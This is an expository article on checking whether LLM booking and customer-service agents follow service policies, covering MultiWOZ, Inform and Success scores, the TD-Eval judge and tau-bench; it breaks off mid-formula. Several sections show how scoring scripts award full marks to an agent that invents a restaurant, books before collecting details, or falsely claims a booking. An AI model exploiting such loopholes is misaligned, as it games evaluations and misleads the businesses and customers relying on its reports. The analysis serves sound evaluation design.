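# Checking whether LLM agents follow service policies in booking and customer-service conversations

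## How booking agents work and what a service policy asks of them

A booking agent is a computer program that talks with customers in ordinary language and carries out tasks for them, such as reserving a table, a hotel room or a train seat. Researchers classify these programs as task-oriented dialogue systems. Recent ones run on large language models (LLMs), which generate text and can also send commands to other software. A business that uses an LLM agent to serve customers usually gives it a service policy, a set of written rules for what the agent must, may and must not do, and in what order. A typical rule is "Collect the date and party size before booking."

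Checking whether an agent followed the policy is harder than checking whether the customer got a table, because the agent can break a rule early in the conversation and still make a valid reservation. Researchers rate each reply against the written policy, compare the final records with the correct ones (as the airline and retail benchmark τ-bench does), or write code that verifies each required step.

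### From the customer's message to the booking

When a customer asks for a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre of town, the agent first turns the request into slots, which are named details with values. Here the food is Italian, the price range is cheap and the area is the centre. The agent sends these values to a restaurant database, which returns the matching entries, perhaps four of them, each with a name, an address and a phone number. In its reply, the agent might name one of the four or ask a question that narrows them down. Once the customer has picked a restaurant, the agent still needs the day, the time and the number of people before it sends the booking command. That command returns a reference number, which the agent passes on to the customer. A turn is one customer message and the agent's reply to it, so the whole request might take three or four turns.

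Baidya, Das and Gao (2025), in *The Behavior Gap*, built an agent of this kind on GPT-4o and two other models. They gave it eight commands, called tools. Four search for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions, and four book restaurants, hotels, trains and taxis. The model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, a scheme known as ReAct. In a design like this, the language model decides at every turn whether to ask, search or book. Only its instructions and any checks the programmers put into the booking tools can prevent it from booking too early.

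Earlier LLM systems split the work into fixed stages. In *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, Hudeček and Dušek (2023) first asked the model for the current slot values and then separately for the reply. The models of that time tracked slots worse than specialised systems, though some wrote fairly good replies when the researchers supplied the correct values. So an agent may follow the rules and still make a bad booking because it misread a slot.

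### The Cambridge conversations

Most of the restaurant, hotel, train, taxi and attraction examples in this field come from *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of typed conversations between people. "WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz, a set-up in which a person plays the machine. One crowd worker played a tourist in Cambridge and received a task in instalments, for example to find a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, book it for three people and five nights from Monday, and then find a restaurant in the same area for the same group. Another played a clerk at an information centre and searched a database through a web form, which automatically recorded the slot values as the clerk typed in the tourist's wishes. Some tasks began with wishes that no entry in the database could meet, so the tourist had to fall back on an alternative.

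The result was 10,438 conversations from 1,249 workers. Of these, 3,406 stay within a single domain (a topic such as hotels or trains) and 7,032 cross between two and five. Single-domain conversations average about 9 messages, counting both sides, and multi-domain ones average about 15. The collection has seven domains, but research often uses five. *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) explains that the hospital and police domains are left out because they have very few conversations, all in the training portion. Of the remaining domains, restaurants, hotels, trains and taxis include booking, while attractions involve only finding a place and getting information about it.

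MultiWOZ records what clerks did, but it came without a service policy. Budzianowski and colleagues describe a clerk who looks at the search results and either asks for more details or gives the information, with no rules for choosing between them. Anyone who wants to test policy compliance on these conversations has to write the rules afterwards, as *TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did for its rating method. The tasks are also simpler than what businesses now want. *ATOD*, a newer benchmark, covers agents that handle interleaved goals, keep track of long conversations and offer help unprompted.

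### Two meanings of "policy"

Older dialogue research uses "policy" to mean the component that decides the agent's next action, rather than a rulebook. Takanobu, Liang and Huang (2020) define it this way in *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition*, and write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The state combines the customer's latest move, the agent's previous move, the slots filled so far and the number of database matches. An action might be telling the customer that the restaurant's food is Italian.

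The system learned such a policy from rewards, by trial and error; researchers did not write it down. *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used as its baseline a hand-written reward that gave 80 points for a successful conversation, and deducted 40 for a failed one and 1 for every turn, to encourage brevity. Under that scheme, an extra question improves the expected score only if it makes success more likely. A system could therefore score very well without learning to read the booking back to the customer, even if the restaurant wanted it to.

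The business sense of "policy" is also several years old. *AnyTOD* (2022) describes ABCD, a 2021 collection of service conversations, as a setting where the agent must balance the customer's wishes against constraints from "task policies". From here on, "service policy" means the business's rules. An LLM agent still has a policy in the learned sense, since it must somehow choose its next move, but that choice now happens inside the model. Hudeček and Dušek call the policy in their system "implicit".

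### Four kinds of rule

Most service rules for booking agents fall into four groups:

- Information to collect first. Before booking a train, the agent must know the day of travel and the number of passengers.
- Order of actions. The agent must book the hotel before it orders a taxi to the hotel's door.
- Limits on recommendations. If more than ten restaurants match, the agent gives the number of matches and asks for another detail instead of listing names. Acikgoz and colleagues put a rule like this in their instructions to human raters.
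- Forbidden actions. The agent must not confirm a table at a time that the restaurant has refused.

A booking order is a rule that certain details, checks or earlier bookings must come before a booking is made, so it can draw on both of the first two groups. A skipped step is a required question, check or confirmation that the agent leaves out or gets to too late. Skipped steps are hard to spot because the checker has to notice something missing, which requires a list of what should have happened.

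To check whether an agent followed a recommendation limit, the checker needs both the conversation and the database result the agent had when it replied. A reply that names two restaurants follows the policy if only two match the user's request, but the same reply breaks it if forty match.

MultiWOZ helps least with forbidden actions. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, note that the organisers sometimes told clerks to refuse a booking at a particular time and accept it once the customer had changed the request. But the database holds no information about availability, so some later systems took the answer from the human annotations during testing, while others ignored it and behaved randomly. Neither approach tests whether an agent respects a refusal.

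### Inform and Success

For years the standard scores on MultiWOZ were Inform and Success. Roughly, Inform measures whether the agent ended up offering something that fits the customer's wishes, and Success measures whether it also gave every detail the customer wanted, such as a phone number or postcode.

The exact version matters for what follows. For each domain $k$ in the customer's goal, let $G_k$ be the database entries that satisfy the goal, $E_k$ the entries that the scoring script records as the agent's last offer, $R_k$ the details the customer wants and $M_k$ the details the agent mentioned. In Nekvinda and Dušek's implementation, a conversation passes Inform if

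$$\emptyset \neq E_k \subseteq G_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

and passes Success if it passes Inform and also $R_k \subseteq M_k$ for every $k$. The reported rates are the shares of conversations that pass.

The weak point is how the script determines $E_k$. Before scoring, researchers replace the names, addresses and numbers in the agent's replies with placeholders, so any restaurant's name becomes "[name]". When the script reaches that placeholder, it queries the database with the current slot values and records the results as the agent's offer, without checking the name the agent actually wrote.

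An agent can therefore get perfect Inform and Success scores even if it makes up a restaurant. In a hypothetical case, a customer wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre, its phone number, and a table for four on Friday at seven. The customer's first message mentions only the food, the price and the area. The agent recommends Trattoria Fiorella, says it has booked a table there, and gives a phone number. No Trattoria Fiorella exists, and the agent never asked about the day, the time or the size of the party. The script finds a name placeholder, searches for cheap Italian restaurants in the centre, gets real ones that all satisfy the goal, and awards Inform. It then finds a phone placeholder and awards Success.

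Real systems have made both mistakes. Nekvinda and Dušek print a conversation in which a customer agrees to a cheap Chinese restaurant and asks the agent to book it and send the address. In the original conversation, the human clerk gave the address and asked for the day, time and number of people. UBAR, a system built on the older language model GPT-2, instead announced that it had made the booking, and it passed on both Inform and Success. Nekvinda and Dušek use the example to explain how the scores are calculated and do not comment on the early booking. Acikgoz and colleagues show an agent that told the customer about a matching restaurant even though its database search had found none. The agent replaced the false offer in later turns, and because only the last offer counts, its Inform and Success scores were also perfect.

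The scores also vary because research groups compute them differently. Some accept any overlap between $E_k$ and $G_k$, and others draw one entry at random. When Nekvinda and Dušek rescored 13 systems with one script, a system called DAMD had a Success rate of 47.6%, while its developers had reported 60.4%. The human clerks' replies reached only 90.9%.

Li and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting a task as complete only if the agent had also made a booking that met the customer's requirements. This should exclude reservations with no day or party size, but an agent that books for two, learns that four people are coming, and rebooks would still pass.

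### Simulated customers and model judges

To test an agent on a whole conversation, someone has to play the customer. The easy option is to replay the recorded customer's lines, but they may no longer fit once the agent does something reasonable that the original clerk did not. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about Indian restaurants. The clerk had asked about price, but the agent under test asks about area, and the recorded customer answers "Expensive would be great," which leaves the agent's question unanswered. Replay can also make an agent look better than it is. In the scoring that Nekvinda and Dušek describe, the agent receives the original human conversation as its history at every turn, so if it skips a question, the next turn's history shows the clerk asking it.

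A user simulator avoids this by having a language model play the customer. The model starts with a goal, made up of constraints (a Japanese restaurant in the centre) and requests (the phone number), and writes each message in response to the agent's last one. Cheng and colleagues' simulator also keeps a list of unfinished goals and stops when the list is empty. With it, one system's Success rate rose from 85.4% under replay to 91.0%. When they trained the simulator and agent together to maximise success, the rates came close to 98%, but the two may simply have adapted to each other, and Cheng and colleagues found that such training might hurt the quality of the replies. Baidya and colleagues distrust simulators because a simulated customer may miss the nuances of human behaviour, and its errors can compound over many turns. They instead used real conversations, giving the agent the human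 exchange up to a certain point and comparing its next reply with the human expert's. This seems a fair way to examine single replies, but it cannot show whether an agent working alone would have collected the party size before booking, because the human expert has handled everything up to that point.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's replies. It typically receives instructions, the conversation so far, the customer's latest message, the database result and the agent's reply, and returns a score from 1 to 5, sometimes with a sentence or two of justification. The instructions largely determine what the score measures. Baidya and colleagues had GPT-4o score coherence, specificity, effectiveness and customer satisfaction, none of which covers whether the agent kept to a business's rules. To validate the judge, they confirmed that conversations that passed the MultiWOZ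 success measure scored higher than those that failed. But a conversation can pass that measure even if it contains a premature booking, so this result is little evidence of whether a judge would notice one.

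## Rating each reply against a written policy

TD-Eval, a method from Acikgoz and colleagues, has a judge score every reply the agent makes. The judge's instructions include a short service policy for each type of booking, whereas the judge that Baidya and colleagues built had no business rules to apply.

### The case for checking every reply

Whether an agent kept to a recommendation limit has to be judged at the time of the reply, because the customer's wishes and the database result may both have changed by the next turn. Acikgoz and colleagues argue that a score computed after the conversation ends cannot show this, because a later correct reply hides the earlier mistake. They call the result an "accountability gap" on their project page. The customer has still heard something false or received a reservation for the wrong number of people.

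*Workflow-Guided Response Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Min, Sodhi and Ramakrishnan, 2023) makes a similar argument about customer service. In its example, a customer complains that a promotional code has expired. Under the company's procedure, the agent must pull up the account and check in the system that the customer qualifies before offering a new code. An agent that offers the code straight away has skipped the check, even though it gives the customer what they wanted and the customer may well turn out to qualify.

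Inform and Success can be computed only if somebody has written down the customer's goal. A judge with a policy needs only the conversation, the database results and the rules, so a business could run it on conversations with real customers, whose goals nobody recorded in advance. I think this is the main attraction for a restaurant or hotel chain, though it only matters if the judge is accurate. A low score on a particular turn also helps developers find the fault, which knowing only that the conversation failed does not.

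Acikgoz and colleagues also object that the older scores are all-or-nothing. An agent that suggests the wrong cuisine in the right part of town gets the same failing score as one that suggests the wrong type of venue in the wrong part of town. A five-point scale can separate the two. They recommend using TD-Eval alongside the older scores.

### What the policy prompt contains

TD-Eval gives each reply three ratings from 1 to 5, for how well it fits the conversation, agrees with the database, and complies with policy. Each rating has its own prompt. The policy prompt has separate versions for restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and attractions because their slots and rules differ.

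The restaurant version begins with the slots that a request can carry and four criteria:

- Number of suggestions. The agent should name options only when the search has returned few enough of them.
- Information gathering. The agent should ask for the required details before it suggests or books anything.
- Timing. The agent should not suggest or book too early in the conversation.
- Alignment with policy. The agent should not depart from the flow that the policy sets out.

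The four criteria overlap a good deal. An agent that books a table without knowing the party size has failed to gather information, acted too early and departed from the prescribed flow. The judge gives one score for all four, and the guide does not specify whether such an error counts as one fault or three.

A protocol comes next, which links the database result to the right kind of reply, followed by a scoring guide with five levels. In the version for human raters, a "Very Good" reply follows the policy fully, with no errors or omissions. A "Good" reply leaves minor room for improvement. A "Fair" reply follows the policy sufficiently but could clearly be more complete or better timed. A "Bad" reply does not follow the policy adequately, though it may follow part of it. A "Very Bad" reply fails to follow the policy and is also incomplete or incoherent.

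The judge receives the conversation, the agent's reply and the database result, which it needs to check recommendation limits. Baidya and colleagues gave their judge the message, the history and the reply but no database result, so it could not have checked such a limit even if given the rule.

The judge must return a score first and then a justification of at most two sentences. A language model like GPT-4o generates text in order, so it produces the score before the justification and cannot use the justification to correct it. The justification may still help a person who reviews the scores.

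As a baseline, Acikgoz and colleagues also used LMUnit, a model that scores a reply against questions in plain language. They wrote one question each for the number of suggestions, information gathering and timing. They averaged the three scores into one, though separate scores could have shown which rule the agent broke. The baseline agreed with human raters less than TD-Eval did.

### Which details the agent needs

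*NeuralWOZ* (Kim, Chang and Lee, 2021), a method for generating artificial conversations, lists the MultiWOZ slots for each domain but doesn't mark any as required, so the list is not a rule about which slots to collect. *clem* (Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025), a framework for testing booking agents, defines search and booking commands for restaurants, hotels and trains, and specifies which details some of those commands must have.

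The table below combines the two. The restaurant and train requirements come from the commands of Chalamalasetti and colleagues. Their hotel command labels the phone number, postcode and address as optional but is less clear about whether the other details are required. The hotel row therefore uses the hotel's name and the three slots that Kim and colleagues tag as booking details. Neither work sets requirements for taxis, so the taxi row is based on what a driver would need to know.

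| Domain | Slots that can narrow a search | Needed to search | Needed to book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | food, price range, area, name | none | name, day, time, number of people; the command also requires food, price range and area |
| Hotel | price range, type, area, stars, parking, internet, name | none | name, first day, number of nights, number of people |
| Train | departure station, destination, day, departure time, arrival time | none | all five search slots, number of people, train ID |
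| Taxi | no search | not applicable | pick-up place, destination, and either a pick-up time or an arrival time |

"None" in the third column describes the software, and a service policy can be stricter. For example, a business might reasonably forbid a train search without a departure station or destination, because it would match much of the timetable.

The taxi row shows why a policy needs more than a list of slots. Kim and colleagues list four for taxis: departure place, destination, departure time and arrival time. A customer who wants a taxi at six o'clock has no reason to give an arrival time, and one who must be at the restaurant by seven may not care when the taxi comes. A judge that treats all four slots as required will mark down an agent for not asking a pointless question, while one that treats them all as optional will accept a taxi booking with no time at all. The policy therefore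 has to require either a departure time or an arrival time. Trains have the same two time slots but need a different rule, because the timetable gives both times once the customer has chosen a train.

The restaurant command requires the type of food, the area and the price range, but a customer who already knows which restaurant they want should not have to state any of these, because the agent can copy them from the database entry. The agent therefore does not always need to ask the customer for a required field. Requiring a field also does not guarantee that the agent will ask when it should. Chalamalasetti and colleagues found that, in tasks that crossed domains, models sometimes assumed missing details, such as the hotel's area or the type of food, and booked the wrong option.

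Kim and colleagues' labels distinguish a slot for which the customer has no preference from one the customer has not mentioned yet. A policy needs the same distinction, because otherwise an agent that asked about price and was told "anything is fine" would appear never to have collected the price range.

TD-Eval's restaurant prompt has a simpler gap, because the slot list printed in the paper omits the area and the day. A restaurant cannot hold a table without knowing the day, and asking about the area is one of the most natural ways to narrow the search when too many places match. Acikgoz and colleagues gave the agents and the judge the same policy instructions, so if both took the list literally, the agent would never ask for the day and the judge would have no grounds to fault the agent.

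The protocol mentions missing "vital details", which leaves room for common sense, and a capable model would probably treat a missing reservation date as one. The judge is then filling in the policy from its general knowledge of restaurants. This may work for table and train bookings, but it is less likely to work for a rule that only one business has, such as taking a deposit for parties of more than six.

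### When the agent may name restaurants

The recommendation limit exists in two versions, one for the judge and one for the human raters who checked it.

The judge's version depends on whether the database returned a count or entries. For a count, the agent should give the number of matches and ask for more information if needed to narrow them down. For entries, the agent should ask for any vital details that are still missing, and otherwise present the relevant entries. The rule doesn't include the numerical threshold for returning a count instead of entries, which is set in the search software.

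Human raters instead received the rule mentioned earlier for more than 10 matches. With fewer than 10, the agent should ask for missing vital details or present the entries. The instructions do not cover exactly 10, so a rater and a judge could disagree over a search with 10 results without either making a mistake. This will rarely matter, and writing "10 or fewer" would fix it.

The two versions agree only if the software switches from returning names to returning a count at about 10 matches. The search commands of Chalamalasetti and colleagues instead return at most five entries, however many match. If forty restaurants match, the judge receives five names, classifies the result as returned entries, and allows the agent to list them. A rater who counts the entries would allow this too. To apply a recommendation limit here, the designer would have to add the total number of matches to the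 judge's input.

Neither version deals properly with a search that returns no results. The raters' rule for fewer than 10 results tells the agent to present the relevant entries, but here there are none to present. The sensible reply is to tell the customer that nothing matches and offer to relax one of the requirements. If the agent recommends a restaurant anyway, TD-Eval's separate rating for agreement with the database should catch the mistake, but the policy rating has no clear rule for it.

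It is also unclear whether "Provide the relevant entries" means the agent must name all the matching entries or only a sensible selection. Many clerks would pick one and recommend it. Chalamalasetti and colleagues instruct one of their agents to present all the options and not to choose for the customer. An agent that recommends one restaurant out of four breaks that policy but arguably follows TD-Eval's. Both policies are reasonable, so the business has to choose one and write it down.

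### Scoring a four-turn conversation

The table below applies the restaurant prompt to a hypothetical conversation. At each turn, it compares a reply that follows the policy with one that does not. The scores are ones a careful reader might give using the five levels.

| Turn | What the agent knows | Compliant reply | Non-compliant reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer wants to eat in the centre. The database returns a count of 42. | Gives the number and asks about food or price. Score: 5 | Names three restaurants. Score: 2 |
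| 2 | The customer asks for cheap Italian food. The database returns four entries. | Names all four and asks which one the customer would like. Score: 5 | Announces a table for tonight at one of them. Score: 1 or 2 |
| 3 | The customer picks one and asks for a table on Friday. | Asks for the time and the number of people. Score: 5 | Books for two people at seven. Score: 1 or 2 |
| 4 | The customer wants half past seven, for four people. The restaurant refuses that time. | Reports the refusal and asks about another time. Score: probably 5 | Books eight o'clock without asking. Score: anywhere from 1 to 3 |

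The compliant column is fairly easy to score. The other column is harder, partly because a "Very Bad" reply, the lowest level, must fail to follow the policy *and* be incomplete or incoherent. The agent that books for two at seven has written a clear, complete, polite message. A literal reading of the guide gives this reply a 2, although it may be the worst thing the agent could have done for the restaurant at that point. LLM agents rarely write incoherent replies, so on this reading they would hardly ever get the lowest score.

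The word "vital" is ambiguous at turn 2, when the agent does not yet know the day, the time or the party size. If these details are already vital, the agent should ask for them before it names any restaurants, and the reply in the compliant column is wrong. If they become vital only when the customer wants to book, the reply is fine. Most people would choose the second reading, since customers usually want to know what is available before they commit to a time, but the prompt allows either. A table of required slots for each action, like the one above, would remove the ambiguity.

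At turn 3, an agent might ask only for the time, intending to ask about the number of people next. A judge could give this a 5 because asking one question at a time is normal, a 4 for a minor shortcoming, or a 3 because the question is incomplete. The levels differ by words such as "mostly" and "sufficiently", which are little help in choosing a score.

The protocol doesn't cover turn 4, which concerns a refused booking, because both of its branches deal with search results, either a count or a list of restaurants. The judge would have to use the general criteria instead, perhaps by treating eight o'clock as a detail that the agent should have collected first. How low to score the reply would be a subjective choice.

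Errors that carry over into later turns are also hard to score. Suppose the agent books for two at turn 3, learns at turn 4 that there are four people, and corrects the booking. The correction is right, so the reply at turn 4 may deserve a 5. But the judge can see the earlier mistake in the history, and the guide does not specify whether to count it again. Separate scores are meant to assign each fault to the turn where it occurred, which is a reason to count this one only at turn 3.

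Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that worked examples or a scoring guide tailored to a particular service could improve the ratings. The obvious change is to tie the score levels to specific faults. A restaurant could specify that any booking made without the day, time or party size scores 1, however well the agent phrases it, and that an agent loses no points for asking for the missing details one at a time.

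Some rules do not fit a single-domain prompt. For example, a rule that the agent must book the hotel before ordering a taxi there belongs partly to the hotel policy and partly to the taxi policy. Either prompt could include the rule, but the designer has to remember to add it.

### The scores in early 2025

Acikgoz and colleagues tested nine models on 100 MultiWOZ dialogues and all 165 τ-bench dialogues. The agents held new conversations with a simulated customer, whose goals came from these dialogues. GPT-4o played both the customer and the judge. The average policy-compliance scores were as follows:

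| Model | MultiWOZ | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.42 | 4.61 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 4.39 | 4.48 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4.17 | 4.45 |
| Mistral-Large | 4.11 | 4.27 |
| GPT-4o | 4.03 | 4.36 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.03 | 4.26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.90 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.39 | 3.51 |

The broad order is believable. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the group, comes last on both benchmarks, and o1, which reasons at length before it answers, comes first. The small differences are much less reliable. The TD-Eval conversations sampled for human rating averaged 5.4 turns, so 100 dialogues probably contain about 500 replies. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1, the average has a standard error of about 0.045, or more if scores within a conversation tend to be similar. The gap of 0.03 between o1 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet on MultiWOZ is smaller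 than this error, while the gap of 0.39 between o1 and GPT-4o is much larger.

An average of 4.4 sounds like good compliance, but it is compatible with very different behaviour. Take the four-turn conversation above, without the refused booking, and add a fifth turn in which the customer says thank you and the agent says goodbye. One agent follows the policy perfectly except that it always books for two at turn 3, which earns a 2. Another never makes a serious mistake but has minor room for improvement in three of its five replies. Their averages are

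$$\frac{5+5+2+5+5}{5} = 4.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4+4+4+5+5}{5} = 4.4.$$

The first agent books too early in every conversation, yet its average is about the same as o1's. The other eight models all scored lower on MultiWOZ. The average therefore can't rule out that o1 behaved like the first agent, though nothing here suggests that it did. The share of conversations in which no reply scored below 4 would distinguish the two agents, because it would be 0% for the first and 100% for the second.

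Easy turns make the problem worse because a goodbye, which can hardly break a booking rule, counts as much as the reply that makes the reservation. Adding harmless turns would raise an agent's average without reducing the number of rules it breaks. The average also combines all four criteria and several domains, so a reader cannot tell whether a model names too many restaurants or forgets to ask how many people are coming.

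Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that some models do well on cohesion and factual accuracy but may fail to enforce policies strictly. The MultiWOZ scores support this only for some models. Policy compliance was the lowest of the three ratings for all five models from outside OpenAI, but for none of OpenAI's four. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 3.71 for cohesion and 4.03 for policy. The judge was itself an OpenAI model, so it may have favored the way OpenAI's models handle policies. OpenAI's models of the time may instead have been relatively good at following this sort of instruction, and nine models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

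In TD-Eval's second stage, the judge compares two agents' whole conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie. Each agent starts with an Elo rating of 1,000, which rises more after an unexpected win than after an expected one. Claude-3.5-Sonnet came first, but the results are hard to use beyond that because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures. In the text, Claude-3.5-Sonnet won 571 of 600 comparisons and Mistral-Large came second, while in the leaderboard Claude-3.5-Sonnet won 1,237 of 1,488 and Mistral-Large came fourth. Because the judge compares whole conversations, its preferences do not measure policy compliance separately.

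These results are for models from early 2025 or earlier. *DarwinTOD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a booking system on the later GPT-5.1 and reached 99.1% on Inform and 96.2% on Success on the original version of MultiWOZ. Its main experiments replayed the recorded customers' lines, and it did not measure policy compliance. The scores suggest that a newer model would also do better under TD-Eval, but this is a guess because of the weaknesses of Inform and Success.

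### Yes or no instead of one to five

Two years before TD-Eval, Min and colleagues used a simpler prompt to have a language model judge compliance. The prompt contained the name and a short description of a required action, such as verifying the customer's identity, along with the dialogue history and the stretch of conversation under review. The model answered 1 for compliant or 0 for non-compliant.

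A yes/no answer avoids some of the problems with averages. If an agent complies with a rule in 90% of cases, it breaks the rule in the other 10%, and minor flaws elsewhere do not affect that figure. But a yes/no answer does not distinguish an agent that forgot to ask for a postcode from one that gave a stranger access to an account. A business could give each rule a weight to reflect this difference, which seems cleaner than having the judge detect a violation and assess its severity in the same step.

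The more important difference is that Min and colleagues judged blocks instead of single replies. A block is everything the customer and the agent said between two actions in the company's system. They argue that a single reply often cannot show compliance, because a required action may take several exchanges. To verify an identity, for example, an agent might need to ask for a name, then an email address, then an order number. A judge who rates each reply and expects all three details at once would find the question about the name incomplete, while a judge who rates the whole block would treat it as the start of the verification.

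This objection has less force for restaurant bookings than for the service conversations that Min and colleagues mainly studied. They suggest that actions in MultiWOZ usually finish within one exchange, whereas the service conversations involve more intricate procedures. Per-reply rating is also better suited to rules about what the agent must not do yet than to rules about what it must eventually do. To catch a premature booking, the judge needs only the reply that announces the booking and the history before it, but it needs the whole block to find out whether the agent ever completed an identity check.

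Min and colleagues give human raters another instruction worth copying, which is not to penalise the agent for failing to repeat a step it has already completed. Suppose a customer opens by asking for a table for four on Friday at seven. The agent finds a restaurant, the customer accepts it, and the agent books without asking anything more. Without this instruction, a rater who read "request the required details before booking" strictly would count three skipped steps, although the agent had every detail it needed. The model's prompt included the dialogue history but not this instruction, so the model had to infer how earlier steps should count.

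Three annotators used the same two labels, and on average they found only 46% of the human agents' original behaviour compliant. The trained systems did worse, at between 29% and 35%. The human agents may often have failed to follow the policy, but it seems at least as likely that a block sometimes covers only part of a required action, so a strict rater marks it as a failure. TD-Eval's human raters used a five-point scale, and nearly 90% of their scores across the three qualities were 4 or 5. Because the two studies used different conversations, agents and scales, comparing them does not isolate the effect of the scale. Nor does the gap between "46% compliant" and "4.4 out of 5" show that agents improved that much between 2023 and 2025.

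More recent benchmarks also use yes-or-no judgments. In one of its two approaches, *TOD-ProcBench* (2025) gives the judge the conversation, the agent's next reply and the relevant section of the instructions, and the judge classifies the reply as compliant or as a violation. The benchmark first filters out greetings, acknowledgements and expressions of sympathy, the easy turns that inflate TD-Eval's averages. To create violations, a language model alters an instruction and then changes the original reply as little as possible to reflect the altered version. The correct label for each violating reply is therefore known, whereas TD-Eval has only raters' opinions.

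*CompliBench* (2026), which covers contact centres, gives the judge the whole guideline document and a harder task: for every agent turn, it must identify the guideline that governs the reply and decide whether the reply violates it. Some guidelines, such as showing empathy, apply throughout, while others belong to a particular workflow. On a compliant turn, the judge earns credit only if it finds no violation and names the right guideline, but on a turn with a violation it only has to flag the violation. For the premature booking at turn 3, this kind of judge would return something like "party size before booking: violated", which shows the restaurant which rule the agent broke, unlike a score of 2.

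## Comparing the final records with the correct ones

A restaurant can also ignore the conversation and look in its reservation book. If the customer wanted a table for four on Friday at half past seven, the book should now contain that reservation and be otherwise unchanged. A final-state check automates this by using code to compare the database after the conversation with a correct version that the test's designers prepared in advance.

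The case for this method is strong. Checking whether two databases match doesn't require trusting a judge's opinion, whereas two careful readers might give a premature booking different scores out of five. The comparison also takes almost no computation, so it is easy to repeat. The scoring code doesn't need to contain the policy, because the task designers choose a request that an agent can satisfy in only one way without breaking the rules. An agent that breaks a rule should therefore leave the wrong records behind.

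### How τ-bench works

The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It has 115 retail tasks, about changing, returning and exchanging orders, and 50 airline tasks, about booking, changing and cancelling flights.

The agent's instructions include the service policy. Some of the airline's rules are intricate. For example, a regular member flying economy gets one free checked bag, and a silver member gets two. The agent has 13 tools. Six change the airline's database, for instance by booking or cancelling a flight, and the other seven look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a person.

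GPT-4 simulates the customer. The agent never sees the simulator's instructions, so it has to find out through conversation what the customer wants and what they would accept instead. The simulator sees only the agent's messages, not its tool calls.

When the simulated customer ends the conversation, code computes the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the database is identical to the correct one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires. Each factor is otherwise 0, so the agent gets either full marks or zero.

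In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If only one is possible, the customer will take whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The correct database has the bottle marked for return and nothing exchanged, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". The code only searches for those two strings, so an agent that swapped the two amounts would still pass this check.

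The method depends on each task having a single correct outcome. If the customer would accept a refund to either of two cards, two faultless conversations could produce different records. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each draft task and reworded the customer's instructions until they found no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those the agent rarely or never solved. In a restaurant version, if four restaurants matched "a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre", the designers would have to give the customer another preference or accept any of the four.

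Scoring takes little work, but writing the tasks takes considerable work, and running the conversations costs money. A retail conversation with GPT-4o cost Yao and colleagues about $0.61, including the simulated customer. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, one run through the 50 airline tasks cost between $0.31 and $180, depending on the model and its settings.

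### A ticket that the agent may not change

Yao and colleagues illustrate the method with a customer who has a flight to Los Angeles and wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day instead. If the change is impossible, the customer wants to cancel and rebook. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic-economy ticket, which the policy forbids it to change. The policy does allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the customer booked 21 hours ago. The agent explains this, offers to cancel and rebook, and cancels the booking when the customer tells it to.

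The booking software would have accepted the forbidden change, and the agent's policy states that the software does not check these rules. An agent that made the change the customer asked for would have left an altered reservation in the database and scored 0. An agent that refused the change and did nothing else would also have scored 0, because the old booking would still be active.

The records do not show which rule the agent applied. The full airline policy doesn't allow a change of destination even on a more expensive ticket, so an agent that never noticed the fare class could have refused the change for that reason and then cancelled the booking.

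If the customer had written four hours later, the 24 hours would have run out. Without travel insurance, the customer would then normally not have been allowed to cancel either, and the old reservation would have had to stay unchanged. An agent that refuses every request gets a task like this right, so a test needs enough tasks in which the agent should act.

### Scores with the policy removed

Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the agents' instructions to find out how much the agents relied on it. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the retail rules being closer to common sense.

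This matters for the claim that only a compliant agent should reach the correct records. An agent can comply with a sensible rule without having read it, so a good retail score is weak evidence that the agent would follow an unusual one. Most restaurant rules, such as asking how many people are coming, seem closer to the retail rules than to the airline's baggage allowances. A restaurant test would probably need a few unusual rules to show whether the agent was using the policy.

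A failed check also doesn't always mean that the agent broke a rule, so an agent with a 65% success rate didn't necessarily break the policy in the other 35% of conversations. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail conversations in which GPT-4o was at fault. In about 55% of them, the agent filled in a command incorrectly or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 19%, it dealt with only part of what the customer wanted. In only 25% did it make a wrong decision because it misunderstood the store's rules or procedures.

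### Succeeding every time

A hotel chain may get the same cancellation request hundreds of times a week, in different words. If the agent handles most of these requests correctly, the remaining customers still get the wrong refund. Yao and colleagues proposed measuring this kind of reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks.

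To estimate it, developers run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. The estimate is

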